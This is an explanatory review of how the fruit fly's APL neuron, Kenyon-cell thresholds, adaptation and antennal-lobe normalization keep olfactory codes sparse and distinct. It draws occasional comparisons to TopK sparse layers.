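Lin and colleagues tested the flies' behavior with a pair of similar odors and a pair of dissimilar ones. The similar odors were mixtures of isoamyl acetate and ethyl butyrate in ratios of 4:1 and 1:4. The dissimilar odors were the 4:1 mixture and δ-decalactone, which excites the fly's receptors only weakly. They calculated that the projection neurons' responses to isoamyl acetate and ethyl butyrate correlate at 0.55, while their response to δ-decalactone is uncorrelated with either of those responses.

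Imaging showed that blocking the APL neuron made the Kenyon-cell codes for the two mixtures less sparse and more similar to each other. The code for δ-decalactone stayed as sparse as before and became no more similar to that of the 4:1 mixture. If overlap between codes confuses flies, the block should therefore impair learning only about the similar pair.

Lin and colleagues tested 694 flies, each alone in a chamber 5 centimeters long, with a different odor flowing in from each end. A camera recorded how long the fly spent on each side. The fly then smelled the 4:1 mixture for one minute while receiving electric shocks, and five minutes later it chose between the two odors again. Its score was the increase in the share of time it spent with the odor that had not accompanied the shocks. The researchers expected a subtle effect, so they made the task harder by never presenting that second odor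 during training.

All the flies had the same genes apart from the chance event that switched on *shibire*. Lin and colleagues dissected every fly after its test to see which APL neurons carried the mutant protein, so they didn't know during the test which group it was in. The main comparison involved 265 flies in which either both APL neurons carried *shibire* or neither did.

At 32 °C, flies with both APL neurons blocked learned to choose δ-decalactone over the 4:1 mixture as well as control flies did, but unlike the controls, they failed to tell the two mixtures apart. At 21 °C, where *shibire* leaves the neurons working, the two groups performed alike on both tasks. Before training, the groups had no strong preference for either odor, spending between 47% and 53% of their time with the one they would later learn to avoid. Flies with only one APL neuron blocked did slightly worse than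 controls on the mixtures, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Heat lowered the scores for the dissimilar pair by the same amount whether or not the APL neurons carried *shibire*. Blocking the APL neurons also had no significant effect on learning to distinguish another dissimilar pair, 3-octanol and 4-methylcyclohexanol.

The trained odor was the 4:1 mixture in both main tasks, so blocking the APL neuron made its code equally broad in both. A broad code for the trained odor was therefore not enough to impair the flies' choices. Lin and colleagues concluded that sparseness helps only to the extent that it keeps the codes of different odors distinct.

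### When the neuron loses only part of its GABA

Some earlier experiments seemed to give the opposite result. Other researchers had used RNA interference, which reduces how much of a protein a cell makes, to lower the level of the GABA-producing enzyme in the APL neuron. The Kenyon cells responded more strongly to odors, as expected with less inhibition, but the flies learned better when they had to distinguish 3-octanol from 4-methylcyclohexanol. Lin and colleagues tried the same approach with their two similar mixtures, and in preliminary tests the flies showed no impairment.

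They suspected that RNA interference removes too little of the inhibition. To check, they reduced the enzyme in the APL neuron alone and compared the result with the *shibire* block. Kenyon-cell responses rose modestly in the α′ lobe and not at all in the α lobe. Population sparseness didn't change, and the codes for the two mixtures became slightly less correlated. They propose that a modest increase in activity strengthens the Kenyon cells' output during memory recall while keeping the codes distinct, whereas the much larger increase under *shibire* makes similar codes overlap.

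Feedback would make the circuit resistant to a partial loss of GABA. With less inhibition, the Kenyon cells fire more, which excites the APL neuron more and restores some of the lost inhibition. In the linear calculation above, halving the loop gain raises total activity only as much as blocking half of the Kenyon cells would.

The evidence on sparseness is mixed, however. An earlier experiment that imaged individual Kenyon cells found that lowering GABA production in the APL neurons made the odor code less sparse. Lin and colleagues repeated the reduction with the earlier work's genetic switches, which also affect other neurons, and still found no change in sparseness. If the partial reduction does broaden the code, their explanation for the improved learning also requires the broadening to be too small to matter for odors as dissimilar as 3-octanol and 4-methylcyclohexanol.

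Flies that learn one task better can also do worse on another. Flies with reduced GABA in the APL neuron have trouble with reversal learning, in which the experimenter swaps the punished and safe odors after the first round of training. Lin and colleagues think the first memory is probably too strong for the flies to replace.

### Other explanations for the memory defect

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the APL neuron could have harmed memory for a reason unrelated to sparseness. A decisive experiment would create a memory without odors, by activating an arbitrary set of Kenyon cells, then test it by activating another set, varying the size and overlap of the sets. The technology of 2014 didn't allow this. Lin and colleagues instead point out that they blocked a single neuron with branches only in the mushroom body, and that flies could still learn about dissimilar odors.

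That second point is better evidence against a severe learning defect than against a mild one, which might show up only in the harder task. The separate imaging result makes the sparseness explanation more convincing, because the block changed the overlap between codes only for the odor pair that the flies then confused.

According to *A pair of inhibitory neurons are required to sustain labile memory*, blocking the APL neuron's output after training disrupts an early, unstable form of memory but leaves long-term memory intact. Lin and colleagues kept their flies at 32 °C from before training until after the final choice, so their behavioral test cannot separate an effect on the odor code from an effect on the stored memory. They think an effect on stored memory is unlikely to explain their result, because the proposed mechanism depends on a second neuron, DPM, and flies don't need DPM's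 output for short-term memory of most odors.

Parnas and colleagues raise a different possibility, that the APL neuron does different jobs in the calyx and the lobes. In the calyx it may keep the code sparse by preventing Kenyon cells from firing, while in the lobes it may control how much the cells' output synapses change during learning. Blocking APL with *shibire* stops both functions at once.

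Later experiments have confirmed the APL neuron's effect on Kenyon cells. Bergmann and colleagues, who work in Lin's laboratory, silenced the neuron by a third method. They gave it a channel that suppresses its activity when opened by histamine, then added histamine to the fluid around the brain. Kenyon-cell responses to odors again rose dramatically, but not in hemispheres where the APL neuron lacked the channel. The researchers did not test behavior.

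Mancini, Thoener and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Capacity of Optogenetically Activating a Giant GABAergic Central-Brain Interneuron*, activated the larval APL neuron with light and confirmed that this inhibits Kenyon cells. To their surprise, it also acted as a reward. Larvae that smelled an odor during the activation were later attracted to that odor, and this attraction was weaker when the researchers prevented the larvae from making dopamine. So changing the APL neuron's activity can affect learning by a route other than sparseness.

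*Functional architecture of reward learning in mushroom body extrinsic neurons* reports that larvae learned less well about a single rewarded odor when the APL neuron was either strongly suppressed or strongly driven. The proposed explanation is winner-take-all competition, in which background activity competes with the odor's code when inhibition is too weak, and excessive inhibition silences the code itself. But the adult flies with blocked APL neurons could still learn about dissimilar odors.

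Mancini and colleagues caution against applying findings from larvae to adults, or the reverse. The adult APL neuron exchanges signals with Kenyon cells in the calyx and in all 15 compartments of the lobes. In larvae it reaches only 6 of 10 compartments and sends signals back to Kenyon cells only in the calyx.

In adults, too, the neuron affects more than the ability to distinguish odors. *Memory-like states created by the first ethanol experience* reports that silencing the neuron reduces the alcohol tolerance flies develop after a first exposure. None of these later experiments repeated the test in which flies chose between two similar odor mixtures.

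### How learning and prolonged activity change the inhibition

After a fly learns to associate an odor with shock, its APL neuron responds less to that odor. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Suppression of GABAergic neurons through D2-like receptor secures efficient conditioning*, traced this change to dopamine. The dopamine neurons that respond to shock also connect to the APL neuron and suppress it through a receptor called DD2R. During training, this suppression reduces the inhibition of Kenyon cells specifically for the odor paired with the shock.

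When Zhou and colleagues reduced the dopamine receptor in the APL neuron, the flies learned less well, and the neuron's response to the trained odor no longer declined after training. When Lin and colleagues blocked the APL neuron itself, flies still learned normally with dissimilar odors. These results are compatible because a blocked neuron delivers no inhibition for dopamine to reduce, whereas the neuron in Zhou and colleagues' flies still worked and dopamine could no longer suppress it.

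Flies that learn from two senses at once normally remember the odor alone better afterward. *Multisensory learning binds neurons into a cross-modal memory engram* reports that reducing the same receptor in adult APL neurons abolished this improvement. The proposed explanation is that dopamine inhibits the APL neuron, which lets an additional type of Kenyon cell join the odor memory. A TopK layer with a fixed k has no equivalent, because the number of active latents does not depend on whether an input is worth learning about.

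Prolonged activity also changes the loop. Bergmann and colleagues used heat to keep the Kenyon cells overactive for 24 hours. The APL neuron became less sensitive to the Kenyon cells, rather than inhibiting them more, and the Kenyon cells made less of the sodium channel needed to fire spikes. These changes had opposing effects on the cells' odor responses, which did not consistently fall. The Kenyon cells' reduced excitability became obvious only when the researchers silenced the APL neuron. The previously overactive cells then responded much less to odors than normal cells did.

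## Thresholds inside the Kenyon cells

Even without the APL neuron's inhibition, most Kenyon cells stay silent when an odor arrives, partly because each cell has a high firing threshold and becomes harder to excite for a fraction of a second after each spike. Over days, a cell can also change its excitability and the balance of its inputs.

### How much input a spike takes

Turner, Bazhenov and Laurent (2008), in *Olfactory Representations by Drosophila Mushroom Body Neurons*, recorded the voltage of 71 individual Kenyon cells in living flies, testing each with about ten odors. Their electrodes picked up single spikes, and even inputs too weak to cause one, whereas the calcium sensors of the time typically missed a response unless a cell fired about 20 spikes per second for a full second. Every cell's voltage changed in response to at least one odor, but the cells rarely fired, and some responses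 consisted of a single spike.

The cells rested at about −58 millivolts and fired at about −36. In the team's model, one spike from one projection neuron raises a Kenyon cell's voltage by 1.2 to 1.4 millivolts, and only a little over a third of that rise is left after 11.5 milliseconds. To cover the gap of 22 millivolts, a cell therefore needs at least 16 input spikes at almost the same moment. It needs more than that because the current through a synapse shrinks as the voltage rises. Near the threshold, each input adds over a third less than at rest.

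No single input can make a Kenyon cell fire. Bergmann and colleagues set the maximum response of a projection neuron at 165 spikes per second in their computer model. At that rate, one input would hold a Kenyon cell less than 3 millivolts above rest on average, so at least eight inputs would have to fire at full rate together to make it spike. Turner and colleagues estimated that each cell has about ten inputs, but later counts were nearer six. By this arithmetic, a typical cell would hardly ever fire. The spikes that do occur probably come from cells with stronger synapses or from moments when many input spikes happen to coincide.

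According to Abdelrahman and colleagues, *Integration of the olfactory code across dendritic claws of single mushroom body neurons* (Gruntman and Turner, 2013) found that the fly's Kenyon cells add up their inputs linearly or less than linearly. They therefore probably lack the dendritic ion channels that amplify coincident inputs in the locust's Kenyon cells. They can still detect coincident inputs because their threshold is high and each input fades fast.

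Turner and colleagues also compared responses to eight odors across 24 types of receptor neuron and 40 Kenyon cells. On average, the patterns for different odors were less alike in the Kenyon cells.

### Why a fixed threshold is not enough

A threshold of this kind gives a sparse code only if the input stays within narrow limits. Suppose each Kenyon cell has six inputs, sampled at random from the projection neurons, and fires when at least four are strongly active. If an odor strongly activates 30% of the projection neurons, 7% of the Kenyon cells fire. That share falls to 1.7% if the odor activates 20% of the projection neurons and rises to 34% if it activates 50%. To keep the active fraction of Kenyon cells between 5 and 10%, every odor would have to activate between 27 and 33% of the projection neurons.

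The threshold has just as little room for error. With 30% of the projection neurons active, lowering it from four inputs to three would let 26% of the Kenyon cells fire, while raising it to five would leave them nearly silent, with only 1% firing.

The antennal lobe reduces the problem by evening out the strength of different odors. Luo, Axel and Abbott (2010) concluded in *Generating sparse and selective third-order responses in the olfactory system* that it also makes the responses to them less correlated. But the projection neurons' total firing still differed by a factor of 1.3 between the two odors that Lin and colleagues compared. If the share of strongly active projection neurons differed by the same factor, one odor could activate 5% of the Kenyon cells in the example and the other 12%.

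One threshold also can't suit cells with different numbers of inputs. In the same example, with 30% of the projection neurons active, a cell with ten inputs would respond to 35% of odors, while one with three could never respond. According to Parnas and colleagues, experiments confirm the direction of this effect, since Kenyon cells become more likely to respond to an odor when researchers increase their number of inputs and less likely when researchers reduce it. The Kenyon cells themselves determine how many inputs they have. If there are too few projection neurons, each one grows more connections, and if there are too many, each one grows fewer. In both cases, the number of inputs per Kenyon cell stays the same.

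Inhibition matched to each cell could remove this advantage. In the model by Luo and colleagues, as Abdelrahman and colleagues describe it, each Kenyon cell receives inhibition in proportion to its average excitation, which brings its average net input to zero. A cell with many inputs then fires only when an odor excites them more than usual. But this requires more inhibition than the fly seems to have, since blocking the APL neuron only about doubles the fraction of Kenyon cells that respond.

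### A threshold that rises with each spike

Many neurons fire less and less during a constant stimulus, which neuroscientists call spike-frequency adaptation. Each spike lets calcium into the cell, the calcium opens potassium channels, and the outward current through them makes further spikes less likely. The cell removes the calcium slowly, so the effect outlasts the spike by hundreds of milliseconds.

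Betkiewicz and colleagues built this into a model of the insect olfactory system. Leaving out a small noise term, the adaptation current $I_A$ in each neuron follows

$$\tau_A\frac{dI_A}{dt} = -I_A+\tau_A\,\Delta I\,x(t),$$

where $x(t)$ is the neuron's spike train. Each spike adds $\Delta I = 0.132$ nanoamperes to the current, which then decays with a time constant $\tau_A$ of 389 milliseconds. A rested model neuron needs a steady input of about 0.38 nanoamperes to reach its threshold. One spike therefore raises the input it needs by about a third, and three spikes in quick succession roughly double it.

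The model has 35 types of receptor neuron, 35 projection neurons and 1,000 Kenyon cells with 12 inputs each on average. Lateral inhibition, in which neurons inhibit their neighbors, acts on the projection neurons in the antennal lobe. The model has no APL neuron. The researchers simulated one-second odors with and without each mechanism, and adjusted the other settings to keep the projection neurons' spontaneous firing the same.

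With adaptation, the responding Kenyon cells fired one to three spikes, mostly when the odor began, instead of firing throughout the odor. Lateral inhibition did not change how long the response lasted, but it limited how many cells responded. With both mechanisms, 9% of the Kenyon cells responded to an odor, whereas most of them responded without lateral inhibition. Betkiewicz and colleagues concluded that temporal and population sparseness arise independently in their model.

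In this model, the Kenyon cells' responses were brief mostly because the projection neurons adapted. Removing adaptation from the Kenyon cells alone left their responses just as brief, but when it was removed from the projection neurons alone, the Kenyon cells kept firing after the odor's onset. The projection neurons fire strongly at first and then less, so Kenyon cells with a high, fixed threshold respond only to the initial burst.

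Adaptation in the Kenyon cells may briefly record an odor. The odor's identity remained readable in the cells' adaptation currents for longer than in their spikes. Betkiewicz and colleagues suggest that this trace could help an insect associate an odor with a reward that arrives after the odor has gone.

Lateral inhibition kept the population sparse by slightly delaying many projection neurons, which spread out their initial burst and lowered its peak. Only Kenyon cells with many inputs were then likely to fire. The codes for two similar odors differed most at an intermediate strength of inhibition. With stronger inhibition, the projection neurons' spikes became more correlated, and this shared input made more Kenyon cells fire and made their firing depend less on the odor.

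### Adaptation and inhibition under noise

Lateral inhibition and adaptation both reduce activity, so an insect might seem to need only one. *Seemingly Redundant Modules Enhance Robust Odor Learning in Fruit Flies* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares them on a task with noisy odors. The model has 50 projection neurons and 2,000 Kenyon cells with six inputs each, and only the connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons change during learning. Lateral inhibition again acts on the projection neurons, while adaptation acts in the projection neurons, the Kenyon cells and the antennal lobe's inhibitory neurons. The table gives the share of odors the model identified correctly when distinguishing 1,000 odors.

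| Noise intensity | Neither mechanism | Lateral inhibition only | Adaptation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7% | 98.3% | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | 74.6% | 91.9% | 78.3% |
| 0.2 | 72.6% | 74.8% | 78.8% |
| 0.3 | 59.0% | 53.8% | 69.3% |

Lateral inhibition helped the model most when noise was low and made it worse when noise was high, while adaptation helped at every noise level. The two mechanisms together did better than either alone at low and medium noise, but adaptation alone did best at high noise. When Li and colleagues instead used noise that was correlated over time, as it often is in natural odors, lateral inhibition helped at every level they tested, though adaptation was still better at the highest.

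These results reveal little about the effect of the Kenyon cells' own adaptation, because every version of the model that included it also had adaptation in the earlier neurons. The simulated odors also lasted only 30 milliseconds, less than the 50-millisecond time constant of the model's adaptation, so the task doesn't test what adaptation does during an odor that lasts a second or more. The researchers trained the output connections with backpropagation, which the fly is unlikely to use, but they don't expect this to change their conclusions.

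### Compensation over days

Neurons can also adjust over much longer periods to keep their activity near a set level, which is called homeostatic plasticity. In *Mechanisms underlying homeostatic plasticity in the Drosophila mushroom body in vivo*, Apostolopoulou and Lin (2020) tested whether Kenyon cells do this when their inhibition changes.

They first removed the inhibition by putting tetanus toxin into the APL neuron. In some flies the toxin was present throughout development, and in others only for the last 16 to 24 hours. The Kenyon cells' odor responses were abnormally large in both groups, with no consistent difference between them. If the cells compensated for lost inhibition, their responses should have been closer to normal in the flies that had the toxin throughout development, because those cells had far longer to adjust.

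The opposite change, giving the Kenyon cells too much inhibition, had a different result. Apostolopoulou and Lin put a heat-activated channel into the APL neuron and kept the flies at 31 °C for four days. They then cooled the flies to 22 °C to close the channel and presented odors. The Kenyon cells responded more strongly than those in hemispheres whose APL neuron lacked the channel, and more cells responded to each odor. The codes for different odors did not become significantly more alike, but the whole effect was much smaller than that of blocking the APL neuron.

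Compensation was slow. One day of extra inhibition had no significant effect, two or three days had an effect only in some tests, and four days had a consistent effect. After the extra inhibition ended, the difference faded within one or two days.

Part of the change was in the APL neuron, which responded less to odors after its four days of overactivity. To test whether the Kenyon cells had also changed, Apostolopoulou and Lin heated the flies again during the recordings, which activated the APL neuron equally strongly in adapted and unadapted flies. The γ cells then responded alike in both groups, so a weaker APL response could account for their adaptation. The αβ cells responded more strongly in the adapted flies both during this heating and when the researchers silenced the APL neuron completely, so these cells must have become more excitable or received stronger excitation.

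Apostolopoulou and Lin offer two explanations for why Kenyon cells compensate for too much inhibition but not for too little. The usual remedy for overactive Kenyon cells may be more inhibition from the APL neuron, which can't work if the toxin blocks that neuron's output. Or missing an odor may be worse for the fly than confusing two.

The first explanation fits only partly with the experiment by Bergmann and colleagues described earlier, in which overactive Kenyon cells received less inhibition from a working APL neuron, not more. A marker of neural activity in the APL neuron rose after 15 minutes and was still high after six hours, but returned to normal by 24 hours even though the Kenyon cells were still overactive. In both experiments the APL neuron was overactive and then responded less, so it may be keeping its own activity steady rather than the whole circuit's.

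Compensation can also overshoot. An extra sodium channel taken from bacteria should make Kenyon cells fire more easily. In *Ectopic sodium channel expression decreases excitability of Drosophila Kenyon cells* (2025), however, Bergmann and colleagues report that cells given this channel make less of their own sodium channel and lose their normal spikes.

### Giving every cell a similar share of the work

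These experiments changed the activity of the whole population. Homeostasis could also correct differences between individual cells, which are large. The model that Bergmann and colleagues took over from Abdelrahman and colleagues uses values based on recordings and anatomy. The number of inputs per Kenyon cell ranges from 2 to 11. Most synaptic strengths lie between half and twice the typical value, and thresholds vary with a standard deviation of 26% of their mean. The response of cell $j$ to odor $k$ is

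$$y_j^k=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(E_j^k-\alpha\sum_i E_i^k-\theta_j\right),$$

where $E_j^k$ is the cell's total excitation, $\theta_j$ is its threshold, and $\alpha$ is the strength of inhibition. The sum runs over all Kenyon cells, including those that don't fire, which spares the researchers from simulating the feedback loop over time.

Abdelrahman and colleagues trained this model to approach half of 100 odors and avoid the other half, then tested it on noisy versions of the same odors. They made the number of inputs, the synaptic strengths and the thresholds either uniform or variable, in all eight combinations. The model did best when all three were uniform and worst when all three varied. The uniform model also beat the fully variable one when they changed the number of odors, the amount of noise or the learning rate. With 20 odors, almost 80% of the uniform model's cells had a lifetime sparseness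 between 0.85 and 1, whereas most of the variable model's cells were silent.

The researchers then let each cell adjust itself until its average activity over all odors came within 6% of a common target. In words, their rule is that a cell that is too active raises its threshold, and a cell that is too quiet lowers it. The simplest formula that does this is

$$\theta_j\leftarrow\theta_j+\eta\left(\bar y_j-A_0\right),$$

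where $\bar y_j$ is the cell's average response, $A_0$ is the target and $\eta$ sets the size of each step.

For example, two cells might both start with a threshold of 6. After inhibition, five odors give the first cell inputs of 4, 7, 8, 10 and 12, and the second cell inputs of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The first cell responds to four odors, with an average response of 2.6 across all five, and the second never responds. If the target is 0.6 and $\eta$ is 1, one step raises the first cell's threshold to 8 and lowers the second's to 5.4. Further steps bring the thresholds toward 9.5 and 4, where each cell responds to two odors and averages the target response of 0.6.

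The active fraction, averaged over the odors, stays at 40%. But the expected overlap between two odors' codes (the average of $p_i^2$ from the earlier formula) falls from 32% to 16%, the minimum for that active fraction. TopK doesn't make this correction, because it fixes how many units are active on each input, not how often each unit is active across inputs.

In the full model, a cell could reach its target by changing its threshold, the strength of its excitatory inputs or the strength of its inhibition. All three methods brought the model's performance back to the uniform version's level. When Abdelrahman and colleagues made the task harder by making the model fly's choices more random, all three outperformed the uniform version. A cell in the uniform version can still be unusually active if it connects to highly active projection neurons, and tuning corrects for that as well.

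The three methods differ in realism. Tuning the excitatory inputs produced a range of strengths close to the measured one. Tuning only the thresholds required more variation than is found in real cells. Tuning only the inhibition required the APL neuron to excite many cells instead of inhibiting them, because model cells are silent 80% of the time even without inhibition, so removing it can't make a quiet cell active enough. Abdelrahman and colleagues think that real cells probably adjust several of these properties together.

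In *Regulation of specialists and generalists by neural variability improves pattern recognition performance*, Montero, Huerta and Rodriguez (2015) modeled thresholds that vary between Kenyon cells and found that this variability helps. Their result seems to contradict the premise that variation is harmful, but Abdelrahman and colleagues also found conditions in their own model where variation helps. When every Kenyon cell received the same 24 inputs, variation in synaptic strength improved performance, because otherwise all the cells would have responded identically. Variation also helped when 90% of the cells were active, since it gave a few of them more selective responses. It worsened performance when the code was sparse and each cell had its own set of inputs, as in the fly.

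### Signs of tuning in the wiring

If real Kenyon cells balance their inputs in this way, cells with more inputs should have weaker ones. Abdelrahman and colleagues checked this in a connectome, using the number of synapses in a connection as a stand-in for its strength. In all six subtypes of Kenyon cell they examined, each additional projection neuron came with roughly 6 to 15% fewer synapses per connection. If the reduction is 10%, a cell with seven inputs has only about 5% more synapses in total than a cell with six, instead of 17%. Cells with more excitatory synapses also had more synapses from the APL neuron.

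In two Kenyon cell subtypes, cells with more inputs also received them farther from where spikes probably start, which should weaken those inputs further. One of these subtypes showed the weakest link between the number of inputs and the number of synapses per connection, so different cells may reach a similar balance in different ways.

The evidence comes from one mushroom body in one fly, and a synapse count leaves out much of what determines a connection's strength, but recordings of activity support the same conclusion. *Transformation of odor selectivity from projection neurons to single mushroom body neurons* (2013) used calcium imaging to predict when the signals in a cell's claws would together make the whole cell respond. Dividing the summed signal by the logarithm of the number of claws gave the best prediction, so each claw counts for less in a cell that has many.

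These correlations don't show that the cells track their own activity. Tuning by activity also depends on which odors the fly has met, which is a drawback. When Abdelrahman and colleagues tuned the model on one chemical family, such as alcohols, and tested it on others, it did worse than a model tuned on the test odors, though still better than one with no tuning. A version that set each cell's synaptic strengths directly from its threshold and number of inputs was a little less accurate overall, but it worked equally well with unfamiliar odors. It would also work in a newly emerged fly that has smelled almost nothing.

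Apostolopoulou and Lin's flies did not compensate for lost inhibition, which is another reason to doubt that activity alone tunes the Kenyon cells. Abdelrahman and colleagues suggest that part of the balance could come from a limit on how much synaptic machinery a cell can supply. A cell with more claws would then have fewer synapses in each, regardless of which odors the fly had smelled.

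## How constant the active fraction is, and how evenly inhibition spreads

Even if every Kenyon cell responds to the same share of odors, the number of cells that respond to a given odor can vary. Short accounts of the mushroom body often omit this variation. For example, the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research's *A giant interneuron for sparse coding* describes the locust's GGN as part of an all-to-all feedback loop that keeps sparseness "relatively constant" as input strength changes. By this description, the active fraction is steady and inhibition reaches every cell alike. Both would have to be true for TopK to describe the circuit accurately, since TopK fixes the number of active units and compares every unit with every other.

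To test the first claim, researchers have to separate the number of active cells from the size of their responses. If a population of $N$ cells has an active fraction $f$, and the active cells give responses of average size $a$, the total response is

$$R = Nfa.$$

If a stronger odor raises the total number of spikes by half, the active fraction $f$ may have risen from 6% to 9% while each active cell kept firing two spikes, or it may have stayed at 6% while each active cell fired three. Only the first case contradicts the claim that the active fraction is constant. A TopK layer resembles the second case because it fixes $f$ and lets the activity per active unit, $a$, vary. Imaging that pools the light from many cells measures only the product $fa$, so it gives the same result in both cases.

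### What the antennal lobe has already evened out

Part of the evening out happens in the fly's antennal lobe, before an odor's signal reaches the Kenyon cells. Each projection neuron there gets direct input from its own type of receptor neuron, and signals from the other types through inhibitory neurons that connect many glomeruli. To vary these two inputs separately, Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson (2010), in *Divisive Normalization in Olfactory Population Codes*, chose one odor that excited only the receptor neurons connected to the projection neuron under study, then mixed in pentyl acetate, which excited many other receptor types but not that one. The more pentyl acetate they added, the less the projection neuron responded to the first odor. Drugs that block GABA receptors removed this effect.

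They did this in two glomeruli. In both, inhibition raised the amount of direct input that the projection neuron needed but left its maximum firing rate unchanged. The neuron's firing rate $P$ followed

$$P = P_{\max}\,\frac{r^{1.5}}{r^{1.5}+\sigma^{1.5}+s^{1.5}},$$

where $r$ is the firing rate of its own receptor neurons, $\sigma$ is a constant, and $s$ grows in proportion to the total activity of all receptor neurons. Neuroscientists call this divisive normalization, because the activity of the whole population enters the denominator. The formula also predicted the responses to odors that Olsen and colleagues had not used to fit it, accounting for 95% of the variance in one glomerulus and 87% in the other.

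Suppose $r = \sigma$ and $s = 2\sigma$. The projection neuron then fires at 21% of its maximum rate. If a stronger odor doubles the firing of every receptor neuron, $r$ and $s$ both double, and the rate rises only to 24%. Without the inhibition, the same doubling would raise it from 50% to 74%. The rate still rises slightly because $\sigma$ does not grow with the odor, and $\sigma$ matters most when the odor is weak.

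Olsen and colleagues then applied the formula to published recordings of 24 receptor types responding to 176 stimuli. A single pattern that essentially tracked stimulus strength accounted for 49% of the variation among the receptor neurons, while the leading pattern among the simulated projection neurons accounted for only 25%. Simulated cells that read out the projection neurons also became better at recognizing an odor at three different concentrations. But the normalization was incomplete, and the strongest stimuli still evoked substantially larger responses than the weakest. Olsen and colleagues suggest that flies may use this remaining difference to tell concentrations of the same odor apart.

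The average response can also stay flat while individual neurons' responses change a lot. *An evolutionarily conserved scheme for reformatting odor concentration in early olfactory circuits* (Shen, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed recordings from 110 locust projection neurons during three odors at five concentrations. The average response hardly changed, but as concentration increased, about 31% of the individual responses rose steadily, 26% fell steadily, and the other 43% changed direction.

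Shen and colleagues reproduced this variety by applying divisive normalization to measured responses of fly receptor neurons. The share of steadily rising responses fell from 58% in the receptor neurons to 29% in the simulated projection neurons. With artificial receptor responses, the variety appeared only if the order of the receptor neuron types, from weakest to strongest response, changed with concentration.

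These changes of rank matter for the comparison with TopK because TopK selects units only by the order of their inputs. Even if a mushroom body always had exactly 100 active cells, some of those cells would probably differ from one odor concentration to another.

### Kenyon cells across concentrations

Results from Kenyon cell recordings differ between insects, partly because researchers measured different things. In locusts, Mark Stopfer recorded from projection neurons and Kenyon cells while presenting odors at dilutions spanning several orders of magnitude. The results, first published in 2003, form a chapter of Jayaraman's *Neural Circuit Dynamics and Ensemble Coding* (2007). The firing patterns of single projection neurons varied so much with concentration that a new concentration could look like a new odor. Across many projection neurons, however, the patterns for one odor at different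 concentrations grouped together, separate from those for other odors. The Kenyon cells responded sparsely and to particular odors, and concentration affected some of them more than others.

These findings are about individual cells. The population could still keep a constant active fraction if some cells dropped out at higher concentrations while others joined. A locust that learned an odor at one concentration would then have to recognize it at another through the cells that respond to both.

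The main evidence for flies comes from *Cellular-Resolution Population Imaging Reveals Robust Sparse Coding in the Drosophila Mushroom Body* (Honegger, Campbell and Turner, 2011), a study that imaged the population with a microscope that can distinguish individual cells. *Effect of GABAergic inhibition on odorant concentration coding* (Froese, Szyszka and Menzel, 2014) cites this study as showing that the fly's Kenyon cells, as a population, respond the same way at any odor concentration, but its own experiments on honeybees got a different result.

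Froese and colleagues filled the bees' Kenyon cells with a calcium-sensitive dye and imaged the dendrites while the bees smelled odors at concentrations that decreased in tenfold steps. The signal grew with concentration for all 13 odors. They note that more cells may have been responding, the same cells may have been responding more strongly, or both, because the dendrites of many cells overlap in such images.

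The bee data also include two individual cell bodies. One responded to the four highest concentrations of an odor and the other only to the three highest. This suggests that stronger odors recruit additional cells, but two cells are too few to establish how the active fraction changes. The dendritic signal is also ambiguous because calcium can enter a dendrite through its synaptic receptors even when the cell does not fire. The bee data therefore don't directly contradict the fly data.

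Inhibition limited the bees' responses to strong odors. When Froese and colleagues applied picrotoxin, which blocks one class of GABA receptor, the responses to higher concentrations grew, while those to low concentrations stayed about the same. A blocker of a second class of receptor had a similar but weaker effect. The responses still depended on concentration with either drug, so inhibition seems to compress the range of responses without making them constant. How much of this happens in the mushroom body is uncertain, because the drugs reached the whole brain and picrotoxin also increases the responses of the bee's projection neurons. In addition, another drug that blocks the same receptors as picrotoxin had no significant effect on the strength of the Kenyon cells' responses.

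More recent studies have not settled the matter. *Mushroom body output neurons MBON-a1/a2 define an odor intensity channel* compares two output neurons in fly larvae with Kenyon cells across concentrations of ethyl acetate. It assumes that Kenyon cells are less sensitive to concentration than the output neurons, but the evidence it cites is Stopfer's experiment in locusts. Ling (2025) found that changes in odor intensity only slightly altered which neurons were active in an insect's olfactory system. When the animal adapted to an odor, the same neurons stayed active but their responses shrank, so adaptation changed $a$ much more than $f$.

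Removing concentration from the code entirely might not benefit the insect. A bee smells a flower faintly from a distance and at full strength while feeding, as Paoli and Galizia (2021) point out in *Olfactory coding in honeybees*, and it should treat both as the same scent. But the concentration inside a flower can also indicate how much nectar to expect, and freely moving bees can learn to choose a particular concentration.

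### Unequal odors, equal dendritic responses

Prisco and colleagues looked for normalization at the synapses between projection neurons and Kenyon cells. In the fly's calyx, the claws of about 13 Kenyon cells surround each bouton, or swollen ending, of a projection neuron. The researchers placed calcium sensors on one side of the synapse or the other to measure the signal in the boutons and the signal in the claws. They then compared two odors, 3-octanol and 4-methylcyclohexanol, at the same dilution.

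| Recording site | Number of active sites | Average response of the active sites |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-neuron boutons | similar for both odors | stronger for 3-octanol |
| Kenyon-cell claws, APL neuron working | similar for both odors | similar for both odors |
| Kenyon-cell claws, APL neuron blocked | slightly more for 3-octanol | stronger for 3-octanol |

Prisco and colleagues found no significant difference between the claws' responses to the two odors, but with only nine or ten flies in each group, this is weak evidence that the responses were equal. They also found that the gap between the responses to the two odors was significantly smaller in the claws than in the boutons. When they blocked the APL neuron with tetanus toxin, the gap in the claws grew to about the size seen in the boutons.

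This kind of normalization helps explain how a Kenyon cell can respond to a combination of inputs rather than to one or two strong ones. In the earlier example, each Kenyon cell had six inputs and needed at least four strongly active ones to fire, so 7% of the cells fired when 30% of the projection neurons were active. If a stronger odor doubled the response in every active claw, two active claws would be enough to make a cell fire, and 58% of the cells would fire. The APL neuron prevents this by keeping the claws' responses within a narrow range.

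Odors that evoke equal responses per claw can still activate different numbers of claws. When Prisco and colleagues used the weaker odor δ-decalactone, the average response in the active claws was again about the same as for 3-octanol, but fewer sites were active. With fewer active inputs, fewer Kenyon cells reach their thresholds, even if every active claw responds at the same strength. The APL neuron evened out the strength of each active input in this experiment, but the active fraction of Kenyon cells could still differ from odor to odor.

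Prisco and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism also evens out responses to different concentrations of one odor, because the APL neuron and the locust's GGN respond more strongly as concentration rises. Their main experiments used a single dilution, so they did not test this.

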